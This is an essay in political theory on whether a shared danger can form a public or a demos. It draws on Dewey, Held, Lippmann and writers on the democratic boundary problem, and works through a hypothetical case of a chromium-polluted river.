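# Publics formed by shared consequences and global communities of fate

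## Whether a shared danger can make a people

Political theorists have several terms for people tied together by a common problem. The American philosopher John Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, used "public" to mean people so seriously affected by the acts of others that they share an interest in controlling those acts. The British theorist David Held (2003), in *Cosmopolitanism*, wrote of "overlapping communities of fate", and the German sociologist Ulrich Beck wrote of a world society that forms around man-made risks. Held and Beck had in mind people who live under different governments and may never have thought about each other. A shared threat might lead these people to act together. It might also give them a right to decide together, but that is a separate possibility.

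### A poisoned river

Suppose a river flows through three countries to the sea, and a metal-plating factory near its source starts releasing chromium into the water. The factory's owners, workers and customers deal with each other directly, but the chromium also poisons the water for people downstream. An effect like this, on people who took no part in the act that caused it, is an indirect consequence.

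The exposed population is everyone the poison could harm, whether or not they know about it. It includes the family that drinks from a well near the riverbank, the farmer who floods a rice field with river water, and a child in a distant city who eats the rice. A toxicologist with good maps could identify these people without asking what they think, but national borders would not help her much. Dewey supposed that rivers, seas and mountains had once kept some groups so far apart that, outside war, what one did hardly mattered to another. He thought that anything that stops consequences from spreading tends to create a political boundary. In this case, however, a river carries the consequences across two borders.

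Far more people drink the poison than know about it. At first there may be only dead fish, which the fishermen blame on a hot summer, and a run of skin complaints, which a doctor in the second country blames on washing powder. People have to notice the harm and then connect it with the factory. On Dewey's account, this step matters most, because the perception of consequences generates the common interest. Until somebody makes the connection, the fishermen and the rice farmers suffer from the same thing but, as far as they can tell, have nothing to do with one another.

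If the doctor sends a sample to a laboratory and a newspaper prints the result, thousands of people may object to the same discharge without knowing who the others are or having any means of acting with them. Dewey calls such a public inchoate. He expected new publics to stay that way for a long time because the political agencies they inherit don't fit them. On this river, those agencies are three environment ministries whose powers each stop at a border. The public would begin to organise if the fishermen's unions of two countries jointly hired a chemist and a lawyer. A river commission with its own inspectors would make it an organised public, one with officials or other agencies that act for its common interest.

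None of this settles who may decide whether the factory stays open. Presumably the first country's government issues the permit, and its voters can throw that government out. Those voters are a demos, a set of people entitled and able to govern themselves together. A demos needs both the entitlement and the ability. Even if the fishermen had money, lawyers and a million members, it would still be an open question whether they had any right to close a factory in another country. People might also have every right to share in the decision but no ballot, court or common language with which to exercise it.

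A community of fate, by contrast, consists of people whose fortunes rise and fall together, whether or not they feel any loyalty to one another. Held used the phrase for a world in which the paths of all countries are tightly entwined. In the river case, the community includes more people than the poison harms. The factory's workers may live above the outfall and drink clean water, but they lose their wages if the downstream countries refuse the factory's goods. They would probably still regard the rice farmers as opponents. Held did not claim that sharing a fate produces fellow feeling. He observed that governing now happens at many levels at once, while representation, loyalty and identity "remain stubbornly rooted" in ethnic, regional and national communities.

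The American sociologist Craig Calhoun addresses this gap in *Cosmopolitan Liberalism and its Limits*. He allows that new technologies and patterns of trade put all human beings into a common community of fate, but points out that democracy has usually depended on strong connections and mutual recognition within a particular people. Those ties support collective decisions and keep people loyal when a decision goes against them. Calhoun rightly qualifies this historical generalisation, denying that democracy has an essential scale and saying that national boundaries need not be its permanent limits. It still gives a practical test for the river, which is whether the plating workers would accept the result if farmers two countries away outvoted them.

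### Who votes on who votes

The result of a referendum on the factory would depend on which of the three countries voted. Suppose that in the first country 4 million voters want the factory to carry on as it is and 2 million want it shut. In the second, 500,000 would keep it and 2.5 million would shut it. In the third, 100,000 would keep it and 1.9 million would shut it. If only the first country votes, the factory stays, by 4 million to 2 million. If all three vote as one body, it closes, by 6.4 million to 4.6 million.

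Both counts are correct, but they use different lists of voters, and counting can't show which list is right. An earlier vote on who should take part wouldn't help, because somebody has to draw up the list for that vote too. If people vote on it according to what they want for the factory, a majority on each list will approve that list. The first country's voters will keep the decision at home by 4 million to 2 million, and the voters of all three countries will open it to all three by 6.4 million to 4.6 million.

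The American political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. He argued that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so nobody can use it to settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius quotes that passage in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* and argues that a democratic procedure isn't enough to make a decision democratic, because the right group also has to use it. The British political theorist David Miller concludes in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020) that a democracy with boundaries apparently "cannot be democratic all the way down".

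The basic question of who the people are got little attention for a long time. The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that nearly all the great political philosophers had neglected it. Arrhenius supports this with the example of Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who defined democracy as a system in which leaders compete for the people's vote. Schumpeter's definition doesn't specify who the people are, which does little harm as long as everybody takes the borders of existing states for granted.

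Sincere democrats can disagree about who should vote. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the peace settlement for Northern Ireland, went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London acted for the people of Great Britain. Arrhenius notes that an old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, and that an Irish nationalist would have considered either option a kind of gerrymandering. He finds the same difficulty in Stockholm's referendum on a charge for driving into the city, in which only the city's residents could vote, although people from the suburbs commuted in regularly.

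Miller thinks the usual discussion is too narrow because it treats the list of voters as the only thing to settle. He separates the constituency (who takes part) from the domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (which matters are on the agenda). In the river case, a body elected by all three countries might have the whole river basin as its domain and only discharges into the water as its scope, leaving the first country to run its schools and taxes as before. Such a body would have far less power than a common government, but it would still need an electorate, and the three countries would still have to agree that it should decide on discharges.

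Whelan and Dahl both concluded that democratic theory cannot by itself settle who should be included in the people. Arrhenius disagrees because "democracy" can mean either a practical method for making decisions or an ideal, such as an ideal of how influence should be shared. He grants that the method does not determine who should use it, but an ideal might well imply who should be included, even though no vote could establish this.

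### The all-affected principle

One proposed answer of this kind is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, introduces it with a case much like the river. The United States government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It can hold them over the Nevada desert, where the fallout would harm only US citizens, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout only to Mexicans. It calls a referendum, and American voters choose the border site by a large majority. If existing state borders determine who the people are, nobody can fault the procedure. Arrhenius takes this as a reason to look for a rule that takes into account who gets hurt.

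Theorists word the principle in importantly different ways. Dahl's version, which Miller quotes as the classic one, gives everyone affected by a government's decisions a right to participate in that government, so it assumes that a government already exists. Arrhenius's version covers any decision, but says only that the people it relevantly affects should have influence over it "in some sense". Held goes further and says that people whom a decision significantly affects should have an equal opportunity to shape it, directly or through elected representatives. In the river case, a hearing at which the farmers can speak might satisfy Arrhenius's wording, while Held's seems to require something closer to a vote.

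The word "affected" also needs a limit, and Arrhenius suggests that it should depend on people's interests. For example, the curriculum set by the school board of Waco, Texas, doesn't concern Icelanders, but the hair spray its teachers use could if it damages the ozone layer. By that standard, the rice farmers downstream have a claim to a say about the factory's discharge but not about its canteen. The plating workers also have a claim, since their jobs are at stake.

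Valentini's survey of the debate, *Who Should Decide?*, compares the all-affected principle with its two main rivals. The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to a decision. If that means the people whose conduct the law binds, it includes the first country's residents but excludes the farmers downstream. The affinity principle gives a say to people who share national, social or cultural ties. This would normally keep the three electorates separate, though it might join two of them if the people on both sides of a border thought of themselves as one nation. All three principles are claims about who ought to decide, so none of them implies that anyone will organise.

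### Two claims

The question of whether a shared danger can make a people involves two claims. The causal claim is that a shared danger creates a public. The normative claim is that it entitles the people exposed to it to rule together. A demos has to be both able and entitled to govern itself, so someone who thinks that danger can turn strangers into a demos needs both claims, or needs another source for the missing ability or entitlement.

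The causal claim worth testing is that people exposed to a common danger tend to perceive it, find each other and set up agencies to deal with it. Each step depends on what particular people notice and do, and any step can fail. If a public were simply the set of people whom other people's acts seriously affect, the claim would be true by definition, since the factory would have created a public on the day it opened the valve. Dewey's claim was more substantial. He began from the observation that people perceive some of the consequences of human acts and then try to control the acts, and he offered his account of the public as a hypothesis to explain political organisation. He dismissed theorists who looked for "state-forming forces", so treating danger as one would misread him.

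Evidence that a shared danger created a public has to come from the history of who organised, when, and whether they would have done so anyway. If the only people on the river who organise are nationalists in the third country who had disliked the first country for generations, the poison has given an old public a new grievance, which is much less than creating a new public.

The normative claim needs arguments about what people owe each other, and whether those affected organise neither proves nor disproves it. Suppose the chromium shortens thousands of lives but is too dilute for anyone to notice, so no public forms. If the normative claim is right, the people on the bank still have a right to a share in the decision. Or suppose everyone along the river organises and wins a treaty that guarantees clean water. A sceptic could welcome the treaty and still maintain that the farmers had a right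 only to the water, not to a share in running another country's industry.

Nuclear weapons, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) are good tests of both claims, because each could expose people in every country to decisions in which almost none of them take part. Nuclear weapons are the closest to the river case, since a handful of governments own them, everyone knows which, and people have lived with the danger since 1945. Climate change, which Held lists among the systemic problems that globalisation has created, has no single source like the factory. Billions of people add to it, including many whom it harms, so it is much harder to say whose conduct an organised public should control. The most capable AI systems come from a small number of companies, but informed people disagree about what effects they will have and how bad those would be, and no laboratory test can settle the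 worst predictions in advance. AI also has a short record, so the best available evidence on what to expect is the decades in which a public either formed or failed to form around nuclear weapons and climate change.

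## Dewey's definition of a public

Whether a public formed around nuclear weapons or climate change depends on what counts as a public. Dewey developed his definition in lectures at Kenyon College, Ohio, in January 1926 and published it in a book the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Political Philosophy* describes the book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann, but its opening chapters are about the more basic question of what a state is.

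Dewey observed that people agree fairly well about what kings, judges and sheriffs do, but disagree deeply about the nature of the state. Some see it as the highest form of human life, some as an umpire between social groups, and others as organised oppression. He traced the disagreement to the search for forces that form states, such as a social instinct, the will of God or a general will. He compared this to saying that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power", which only renames the effect.

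### From acts to a state

Dewey summarised his own argument at the end of chapter I. Put a little more plainly, it runs as follows:

1. People act together, and their acts have consequences.
2. They perceive some of these consequences, and then try to secure the ones they like and get rid of the ones they dislike.
3. Some consequences stay with the people who took part in the act, while others reach far beyond them.
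4. Outsiders can't control an act by taking part in it, so they need some indirect means of control if their interest is to have any practical influence.
5. The outsiders whom the act seriously affects, for good or for evil, form a group distinctive enough to need a name, and the name is "the public".
6. When representatives such as legislators and judges look after this group's interest, the public has become a state.

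Dewey regarded everything up to the need for indirect control as ascertainable fact, and the rest as a hypothesis. The division isn't quite as clear as he suggested, because calling the outsiders "the public" is partly a choice about how to use a word.

Dewey's simplest example is a conversation between two people, A and B. It may help or harm either of them, but presumably it affects no one else, so it is private. If it turns out to affect the welfare of many others, it acquires "a public capacity". He gives the examples of a king talking to his prime minister, the Roman conspirator Catiline talking to an accomplice, and merchants planning to monopolise a market. The merchants hold no office, but their conversation is public because it will affect people who aren't part of it.

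"Public" in Dewey's sense doesn't mean "good for society". He partly accepted Adam Smith's point that farmers, grocers and butchers who pursue private profit supply the breakfast table better than philanthropists would. War is a public activity, and one of the most regular activities of politically organised communities, but he thought it would have been infinitely better if some wars had never happened.

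The blood feud shows how a public comes to have officials. Before there were courts, an injured man took his own revenge, and this was nobody else's direct business. But he called on his friends and relatives, the aggressor called on his, and the quarrel could go on for generations. On Dewey's account, a public came into existence when people recognised the harm this did to whole families. They introduced remedies such as composition, a payment accepted in place of revenge, and chose officials to oversee the new rules. A public needs officials because, as Dewey wrote later in the book, it "has no hands except those of individual human beings".

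Another of Dewey's examples doesn't fit the numbered steps if they are read as a timeline. Until the twelfth century, feudal and local courts handled most justice in England. The kings wanted more revenue and prestige, so they used legal fictions to treat more and more offences as breaches of "the king's peace", until the royal courts had a monopoly. No group of affected people set out to create this system, but Dewey held that it became a public function simply by spreading so far. His argument therefore works better as an account of what makes an institution public than as a history of how institutions begin. If governments set up an agency to control some danger, the agency may come to serve a public, but its existence doesn't prove that the people in danger had organised.

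### Too close and too far apart

Dewey thought that some groups are too close-knit to need a state. He quotes W. H. Hudson's description of a village in Wiltshire, England, where a cottager chopping wood drops an axe on his foot. The news reaches the other end of the village, a mile away, and everyone who hears it pictures the blood and feels the wound in his own foot. In such a place, Dewey says, "the state is an impertinence", because people see at once how their acts affect each other, and custom or improvised help is enough to deal with the effects. Special agencies become necessary when families combine into clans and clans into tribes, because consequences then reach people less directly and are harder to see.

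Hudson's village is surely too harmonious. Neighbours cheat each other and parents neglect their children, sometimes even when everyone knows about it. Closeness makes harm easy to notice, but someone still has to be able to prevent it. Dewey recognised this elsewhere in the chapter, where he says that the public steps in when the parties to a transaction are so unequal that one of them is likely to suffer, and gives the regulation of children's working hours as an example.

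Groups separated by seas and mountains, or by unfamiliar languages and religions, are at the other extreme. They have no common interest, so they form no public and don't need a shared state. States belong somewhere between the two extremes, and Dewey didn't expect sharp limits at either end. Villages shade into political communities, and states can pass through alliances and federations into something larger that has a few of the marks of a state.

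Dewey considered his theory the best available explanation of why there are many states. If the state expressed a universal reason or will, we would expect a single institution for all humanity, since a mountain range would not limit universal reason. Hegel and his followers had to suppose that a universal spirit takes up one nation after another. On Dewey's theory, mountains matter because they stop the consequences of acts from spreading. The theory also explains why political forms change. New tools, weapons and means of transport alter how far the effects of an act can travel, and so which people have an interest in controlling it.

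This explains why there are many states better than it explains why a border runs where it does. The people of Detroit and Windsor, Ontario, live across a river from each other and have more to do with one another than either city has with the Arctic parts of its own country. Dewey's partial answer is that political forms persist by their own momentum after the conditions that produced them have changed. But this makes it harder to infer publics from borders, since a border may reflect where consequences stopped several centuries ago and be a poor guide to where they stop now.

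### Which consequences count

Dewey states the theory most briefly in chapter IV, where he writes that "indirect, extensive, enduring and serious" consequences call a public into existence. The harm from the chromium in the river is indirect, and it is extensive because it reaches a great many people in three countries. It is enduring if the metal settles in the silt and keeps getting into the rice, and serious if it damages people's health.

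Of the four, "serious" is the hardest to apply. Dewey admitted that the idea of importance remains vague, but he said consequences matter more if they reach far in space or time, if they are settled and recurrent, and if nobody can repair them. He thought the public had an interest in schooling, for example, because people can rarely make up later for an education they missed in childhood. These are all matters of degree, so no line marks exactly where a public begins, and people have to find out by experiment what to regulate and what to leave alone.

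The same activity can be partly private and partly public. A visit to a doctor is mainly private, since the patient's health and the doctor's income and reputation are at stake. But medical practice affects so many people that deciding who may practise is a public matter. Dewey says much the same about buying land. The sale is between two people, but the law requires them to register it with an official.

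Chapter II also lists four "marks" of the state, which are easy to confuse with the four adjectives. Dewey uses them to test his theory against what states actually do. He observes that states vary with time and place, that organisation becomes necessary when consequences grow in quantity, that states mostly deal with old and established ways of behaving, and that they take special responsibility for children and other dependents.

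If Dewey was right about established behaviour, the public concerned with a new device will tend to form after the device has become part of ordinary life, when it is harder to give up. He regarded invention as a private act, because a new idea has to occur to somebody in particular. Anyone may make a track through a forest, but highways are usually a public concern because so many people depend on them. He also thought it safe to say that people would have destroyed most inventions as wicked if they had foreseen the long-run effects on their habits.

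### The affected and the aware

Dewey's theory contains a tension that none of these examples shows. In chapter I, he says that the public consists of "all those who are affected" by indirect consequences so strongly that "it is deemed necessary" to deal with them in an organised way. In chapter II, he says that the perception of far-reaching consequences is "the source of a public". Which statement one relies on matters little when everybody knows what is happening to them, but it matters a lot when they are exposed to a poison that nobody has detected.

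Suppose the factory has been discharging chromium for ten years and the chromium is slowly damaging people's kidneys, but nobody feels ill yet and nobody has tested the water. These people are an exposed population, but whether they are already a public depends on whether being seriously affected is enough or people must also perceive the effects.

The word "inchoate" seems to offer a solution to the problem. Dewey says in chapter IV that an inchoate public can organise only when people perceive the indirect consequences, which implies that it exists before they perceive them. He was thinking of cases like the American farmers who borrowed heavily during a boom and saw their markets shrink after the First World War. He wrote that many such consequences are "felt rather than perceived", because the people who suffer them don't connect them with their origins. In the river example, the equivalent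 would be people who have a rash and blame their washing powder. It seems reasonable to call them an inchoate public, since they at least know that something is wrong.

It is much less natural to call people who feel nothing an inchoate public. If they were one, perception would be the source only of the public's organisation, but Dewey said it was the source of the public itself. He also uses the word differently in chapter I, where a new public stays inchoate because it can't use the political agencies it has inherited. That is quite a different problem from not knowing that one is affected.

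Some of the trouble comes from the word "interest". A baby can have an interest in a trust fund, in the sense that the baby stands to gain or lose by what the trustees do, without taking any interest in it. Dewey moves between these senses in his summary of chapter I. He first says that perception generates a common interest, and a few sentences later refers to "the interest constituted by their being affected". The people with damaged kidneys have an interest in the discharge as the baby has one in the trust fund, but they have no shared concern that could lead them to do anything about it.

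The same double requirement appears in later work. Midtgarden, in *A Wide View of Democracy and An Inclusive Conception of The Social*, discusses the philosopher Roberto Frega's use of Dewey. On this account, the public is the collective body of all those affected, but it must become aware of its "common-affectedness" to come into existence. Presumably some of the people affected, or others on their behalf, are the ones who must become aware, since a public cannot be aware of anything before it exists.

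This suggests a better way to reconcile the two statements, which is that a public comes into existence when somebody perceives the consequences, and everyone affected belongs to it. Dewey's formal definition can be read this way, since it includes everyone affected but applies only where someone thinks it necessary to deal with the consequences. While nobody suspects the chromium, the people exposed to it along the river are not yet a public. Once the doctor and the newspaper's readers have traced the poison and want it controlled, the public includes the child in a distant city who has eaten the rice and never heard of the factory. This reading also fits Dewey's examples of an affected public in the 1920s, as listed by Midtgarden. They include child workers, who didn't have to understand the labour market to belong.

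This reading has to be applied a little loosely to include people who feel the harm without knowing its source. It also leaves open how many people must notice the harm before there is a public, though one suspicious doctor is hardly enough. Unnoticed harm is no less bad, so the absence of a public is no evidence that people are safe.

People can also perceive consequences that don't exist. Dewey points out that when people believed the gods would punish a whole community with famine, plague or defeat for neglecting them, temples were public buildings and priests were public officials. Religion became private when people came to think that faith and unbelief affected only the person concerned. He says that, given the older belief, persecution is "as justifiable as is organized hostility to any crime". People could build temples and appoint priests whether or not the gods existed, so an organised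 response to a danger is good evidence that people believed in it but much weaker evidence that they were right.

### Who decides what is serious

The phrase "it is deemed necessary" doesn't specify who deems it necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where the public begins depends on judgments about what counts as a consequence, who is concerned, and what is important enough to need control, and Dewey left the content of these judgments very open. People along the river could disagree about all of them. The factory's owner might say that a rash is trivial and that fear of the water isn't a consequence of the discharge, while a shopkeeper who sells fish might say that the fear has ruined him.

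This makes it hard to tell whether the definition describes publics or prescribes what people should do about them. Dewey warned against selecting facts to reach a conclusion about what the state ought to be, and he denied that his conception implied that any particular political act was proper. A description can contain words like "serious" and "necessary" if it reports other people's judgments. For example, a historian can record that a city treated impiety as a public danger without agreeing that it was one.

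But Dewey also said that his conception supplies a criterion for how good a state is, namely how far the public has organised and how well its officers are placed to care for public interests. This resembles judging a knife by how well it cuts, and it works for anyone who endorses that purpose. The factory's owner might agree that states exist to protect outsiders from people like him, and still wish that they did less of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar criticism of Dewey's democratic ideal, that it gives someone with no interest in overcoming barriers of class and race no reason to do so. Dewey would probably have resisted the choice between describing and prescribing, because he thought that political facts change when people change their estimate of them. Even if they do, that doesn't give the owner a reason to care about the farmers.

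On one reading, part of the difficulty is that Dewey uses "public" in two ways. Sometimes it is a tool for analysing politics in any period. In this sense there are many publics, no two ages or places have the same one, and the families caught up in a feud can be a public without ever having had the concept. At other times, "the Public" is something that has yet to find and recognise itself and gain influence over the choice of its officials. The word then expresses a hypothesis about what people might achieve democratically, over time, by associating with one another. Showing that the fishermen of three countries are a public in the analytical sense therefore doesn't show that they are on their way to governing themselves.

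This reading explains why "perception" sometimes seems to mean that a few people notice a harm, and sometimes that the members of a public recognise that they form one. The tension between being affected and being aware remains, because both statements appear in the chapters where Dewey mainly analyses what states are.

A critic could still object that the definition is circular. A public consists of people affected by consequences serious enough to need public control, so somebody has to judge whether they are that serious. If the public makes this judgment, it must already exist. If officials make it, they must be the officials of some public, and the same question arises about that public.

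The best reply is that particular people can make the judgment before there is any public. In a feud, a widow can count the dead without a court. She and a few others may propose a payment in place of revenge, and if it works, other families may copy it and eventually appoint someone to enforce it. Dewey held that all deliberate plans come from individuals and that forming states is an experimental process, which people have to repeat as conditions change. Once a public has organised, it can correct its original judgment, perhaps because people overestimated the harm or overlooked some of the victims. People can also check the facts beforehand. A chemist can measure chromium in a river before there is a river commission, so the theory doesn't explain the commission merely by supposing a need for commissions, as someone might explain opium's effect by its power to cause sleep.

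This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves open whose judgment should prevail when people disagree. Suppose the first country's ministry considers the discharge harmless and the fishermen consider it a disaster. Dewey would tell them to experiment, but somebody must have the power to start and stop the experiment, and at present the ministry has it. The definition of a public doesn't settle whether being affected gives the fishermen a right to share that power, which is a matter for the all-affected principle. Experiment is also least suitable for irreparable consequences, which Dewey counted among the most important. If the ministry is wrong about the chromium, changing the permit won't repair the kidneys of the people who drank the water in the meantime.

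## Why publics fail to organise, and Dewey's view of the world as a whole

In chapter IV of his book, Dewey asked what had become of the public in the United States. The country had plenty of legislators and judges, but he had trouble finding the people in whose name they acted. Only about half of eligible voters voted, and observers often remarked that many of those who did were voting against somebody rather than for anybody. Dewey called this condition the eclipse of the public. He thought the public still existed, since a great many Americans shared an interest in controlling how other people's acts affected them, but they could not recognise themselves as a public and so could not organise as one.

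### What hides a public

American self-government began in places where public business was easy to see. When a few settlers in New England wanted their children to read and write, they formed a school district, built a schoolhouse and hired a teacher through a committee. If the teacher was no good, they presumably soon knew it. By the 1920s, railways, telegraphs and mass production had spread the effects of people's acts across a continent, and Americans suffered from decisions made by people they had never heard of. But they still had what Dewey called "local town-meeting practices and ideas".

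Even people who looked for the origin of their troubles struggled to find it. A voter could once favour free trade or protection and feel that he had a view. But the tariff had since grown into scores of pages of rates on goods he might not recognise by name, and Dewey guessed that not one voter in a thousand read them. He also cited the plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, in which the government had invested during the war to make nitrogen, which both farmers and armies needed. Deciding what to do with it in peacetime involved chemistry, farming, industry and finance. Inventors found cheaper ways to make nitrates while politicians were still arguing, which shows that the facts can change before people have time to understand them.

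Dewey also blamed the cinema, the radio, cheap reading matter and the motor car. He observed that in most circles a political topic ended in a yawn, while people kept talking about the merits of different cars or actresses. He didn't think anyone had invented these amusements to keep people out of politics. This explanation is probably his least convincing. He admitted that amusements had long distracted people from politics, though he thought the supply had become much larger and cheaper. Radio can also inform people, for example by broadcasting a warning about the water.

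People who do pay attention may find that they belong to too many publics at once. Dewey describes a farmer who distrusts the federal government but wants it to regulate the railways, because he ships his crops on them and the rates are too high. An investor who normally favours a strong federal government objects to the same regulation because it might reduce his income. A rice farmer on the poisoned river could belong to one public concerned with chromium, another with freight rates and another with schools, each with different members. Time he spends on one leaves less for the others, and someone who sides with him on chromium may oppose him on freight rates.

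Institutions that earlier publics set up can also make it harder for a new public to organise. The Supreme Court had ruled that Congress lacked the power to regulate child labour. Every party stated in its platform that Congress needed this power, and the last three presidents from the governing party agreed, yet the constitutional amendment to provide it fell far short of the support it required. Dewey took this as a sign of how confused the public was. It could equally be a sign of how hard the Constitution is to amend, since people could easily see that children were working in factories. His more general explanation in chapter I fits the case better. A new public has to break existing political forms, but "these forms are themselves the regular means of instituting change". On the river, only the three governments could sign a treaty that created a commission, and each would have to give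 up some of its own ministry's powers.

These obstacles need different remedies. A good newspaper might help fishermen who are blaming the summer heat, but it would do much less for people who know exactly who is poisoning them and have no office to complain to.

### The farmers' debts

Dewey discussed the case of the American farmer after the First World War at some length. The war created a great demand for food, prices rose, and politicians urged farmers to grow more. Many took out mortgages during the boom. When the fighting ended, impoverished countries could not buy even as much food as they had before the war. Taxes had risen enormously, currencies had lost value, and much of the world's gold had ended up in the United States. American wages and the price of farm implements had also gone up. When deflation came, farmers had higher costs and fewer customers, and they still owed money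 on their mortgages.

This can ruin a farmer who has done nothing differently. Suppose he borrows $8,000 to buy land when wheat sells at $2 a bushel, so he owes the value of 4,000 bushels. If the price falls to $1, he owes the value of 8,000 bushels, plus interest, although the land yields no more than before.

The farmer notices his debt and may blame the bank, but the bank did not cause the fall in foreign demand. To explain that fall, he would have to trace it through war finance, exchange rates and the budgets of European households. Dewey said that farmers had no more control over these operations than over the climate. They could make "a momentary and improvised response", and their distress had become a political issue at home. Angry people can therefore get attention in Washington and still be far from an organised public, because they haven't found out what would have to change.

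The case also fits poorly with Dewey's distinction between people who act and the outsiders they affect. Each farmer who ploughed an extra field added to the surplus that later hurt his neighbours, so the farmers helped cause the harm they suffered. To prevent a repetition, a public would have had to control its own members too. Dewey didn't pursue this, although he described the farmers as "implicated" in the relations that ruined them.

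### Lippmann's challenge

*The Phantom Public* (Lippmann, 1925) had already described a citizen who knows that public affairs affect him but cannot follow them, like "a deaf spectator in the back row". Dewey acknowledged in a footnote that he owed ideas to Lippmann throughout his discussion, even where he reached different conclusions. Dewey had reviewed both *The Phantom Public* and its predecessor, *Public Opinion*, and the German edition of his own book, *Die Öffentlichkeit und ihre Probleme* (2024), includes the two reviews.

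Lippmann drew on a study of Chicago's 1923 mayoral election by Charles Merriam and Harvey Gosnell of the University of Chicago. The city had 1.4 million eligible voters, of whom 900,000 registered and 723,000 voted. About 30 per cent of the abstainers had, or claimed to have, a serious obstacle such as illness. Others complained about the crowds at the polls or said politics was rotten, and about a quarter of those interviewed admitted they had no interest at all. Lippmann refused to scold the abstainers. He spent most of his time watching public business, yet he could not form an opinion worth expressing on every question before the country. He concluded that the "omnicompetent" citizen of democratic theory was an unattainable ideal.

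Much of Lippmann's argument is about time. A civics textbook he read covered everything from city sewers to Indian opium, but it gave no rule for deciding whether to spend Thursday on subways in Brooklyn or on the Manchurian Railway. While a citizen studies one, the other changes. Better schools would not solve this, since teachers can't know which problems their pupils will face in ten years. He also did not see how a mass of people who individually lacked the necessary knowledge could steer public affairs together.

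Lippmann also denied that the facts would settle what to do even if everyone had them. He borrowed an example from Darwin, in which old ladies who keep cats help clover grow, because the cats catch field mice that rob the nests of the bumblebees that fertilise it. This is good for people who eat beef, since cattle eat clover, but bad for the field mice. Lippmann saw the same conflict of interests over the price of wheat. He knew of no principle that determined whether a bushel should buy more or fewer manufactured goods in 1925 than in 1913. By this reasoning, even if farmers traced every cause of their ruin, they would not have shown what anybody owed them.

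### Inquiry and communication

Dewey agreed that the omnicompetent individual was an illusion, but he thought that what people can judge depends heavily on the tools and information around them. A mechanic need not be cleverer than Newton to talk about ohms and amperes, which Newton could not do. In *The Problem of Method*, the last chapter of his book, Dewey argued that nobody could tell how well ordinary people would judge public policy until inquiry and publicity had replaced secrecy and propaganda. He expected experts to discover and publish the facts, and citizens to judge what those facts meant for their common concerns.

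Dewey was much less willing to let experts make the policy. He wrote that the more they become a separate class, the less they know about what the people they serve need. In his comparison, the man who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Elections at least force politicians to ask people about their problems. Dewey also quoted the politician Samuel Tilden, who said that the means by which a majority comes to be a majority matters more than the majority itself. The minority gets a hearing and may win next time. People can't deduce the right price for wheat by debating it, but they may arrive at a policy that the losers will put up with.

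Dewey thought that publishing the facts was not enough to make them known. Newspapers reported crimes and accidents as isolated shocks, with little about their causes. He wanted daily reporting that drew on social science, but he accepted that few people would read a daily sociology journal, so he relied on artists to make the reporting readable.

This reply deals better with the question of who should rule than with the shortage of time. Having a different public for each problem reduces the burden, because the rice farmer doesn't have to master the Manchurian Railway if it doesn't affect him. But somebody has to tell him which problems do affect him, and more publicity gives him more to read. The comparison with the shoe also fails for harms that people can't feel. A man whose kidneys are slowly failing because of chromium feels no pinch, so he depends on the toxicologist to tell him both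 that something is wrong and what to do about it.

In the sociologist Noortje Marres's reading, publics form around issues that institutions have failed to settle. If so, an intractable problem can prompt a public to form as well as hinder it. If the three environment ministries had agreed on a limit for chromium and enforced it, the fishermen's unions would probably not have got involved. The reading doesn't explain every case, though, because somebody has to raise an issue before people can gather round it. In the years before anyone tested the water, no institution had settled the matter of the discharge, yet no public formed.

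### The Great Society

In chapter IV, Dewey used the First World War to show that seas and mountains now did little to keep peoples apart. Every continent took part. Britain was allied with Japan and Germany with Turkey, and travellers could not cash their letters of credit even in countries that were at peace. He called the war "a normal manifestation of the underlying unintegrated state of society", because the ties of trade and finance that spread it around the globe already existed. He compared the situation to the Roman Empire bringing together the lands of the Mediterranean, except that the whole world had now been brought together without a common political organisation.

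Dewey called this web of interdependence the Great Society. In a Great Community, people would know what their acts did to one another and would share an interest in managing the results. More trade and faster ships do not turn a Great Society into a Great Community. Dewey held that people can affect each other as unknowingly as atoms do, and that "we" exists only when people perceive the consequences of what they do together and come to care about them. He credited Rousseau with seeing that interdependence can make things worse, since it gives the strong both the opportunity and a reason to exploit the weak. The plating company, for instance, might be the main employer in a town downstream and threaten to leave if anyone there complained about the water.

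Dewey took the war as proof that people everywhere were exposed to each other's acts but had not organised. He did not expect the existing states to fix this by themselves, since he thought they were among the causes of the war. He wanted the "divided and troubled publics" to integrate and transform the political structures they had inherited.

Dewey's hopes for international institutions rose and fell. In 1918, he saw the League of Nations as a chance to end international anarchy, but the diplomacy of the following years disappointed him. During the Second World War, he wrote that people had been wrong to suppose that physical contact between nations "would automatically create moral unification". He was more hopeful in his introduction to the 1946 reissue of *The Public and Its Problems*, when the United Nations was a year old. He noticed a growing sense that dealings between nations were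 acquiring "properties that constitute a public" and therefore needed some political organisation.

Dewey is cautious here, reporting a growing sense that something is happening without claiming that a world public has arrived. He also leaves open who its members would be. If they are nations, governments could organise such a public among themselves while most of their citizens remained like Lippmann's deaf spectator in the back row.

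### Neighbours and the world

On one reading, Dewey was a global democrat. He wanted international institutions that could make laws, judge disputes and regulate economic life, partly to protect weaker nations from stronger ones. He also wanted publics in different countries to communicate and work together, because he thought agreements between governments would not be enough. In 1946, he put the question of how to create a world government to "the peoples of the Earth, not just their governmental officials", and accused those who thought it impossible of defeatism. These later writings strongly support this reading, although he never systematically set out what global democracy would look like.

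*The Problem of Method* seems to point in the opposite direction. Dewey wrote that "Democracy must begin at home, and its home is the neighborly community." He doubted that people would have much effective regard for distant nations without close experience of their neighbours. He thought a Great Community was conceivable, but said that it "can never possess all the qualities which mark a local community" and that its final work would be to order and enrich the life of local associations. He even preferred talk to print, because he thought that listening made people participants rather than spectators.

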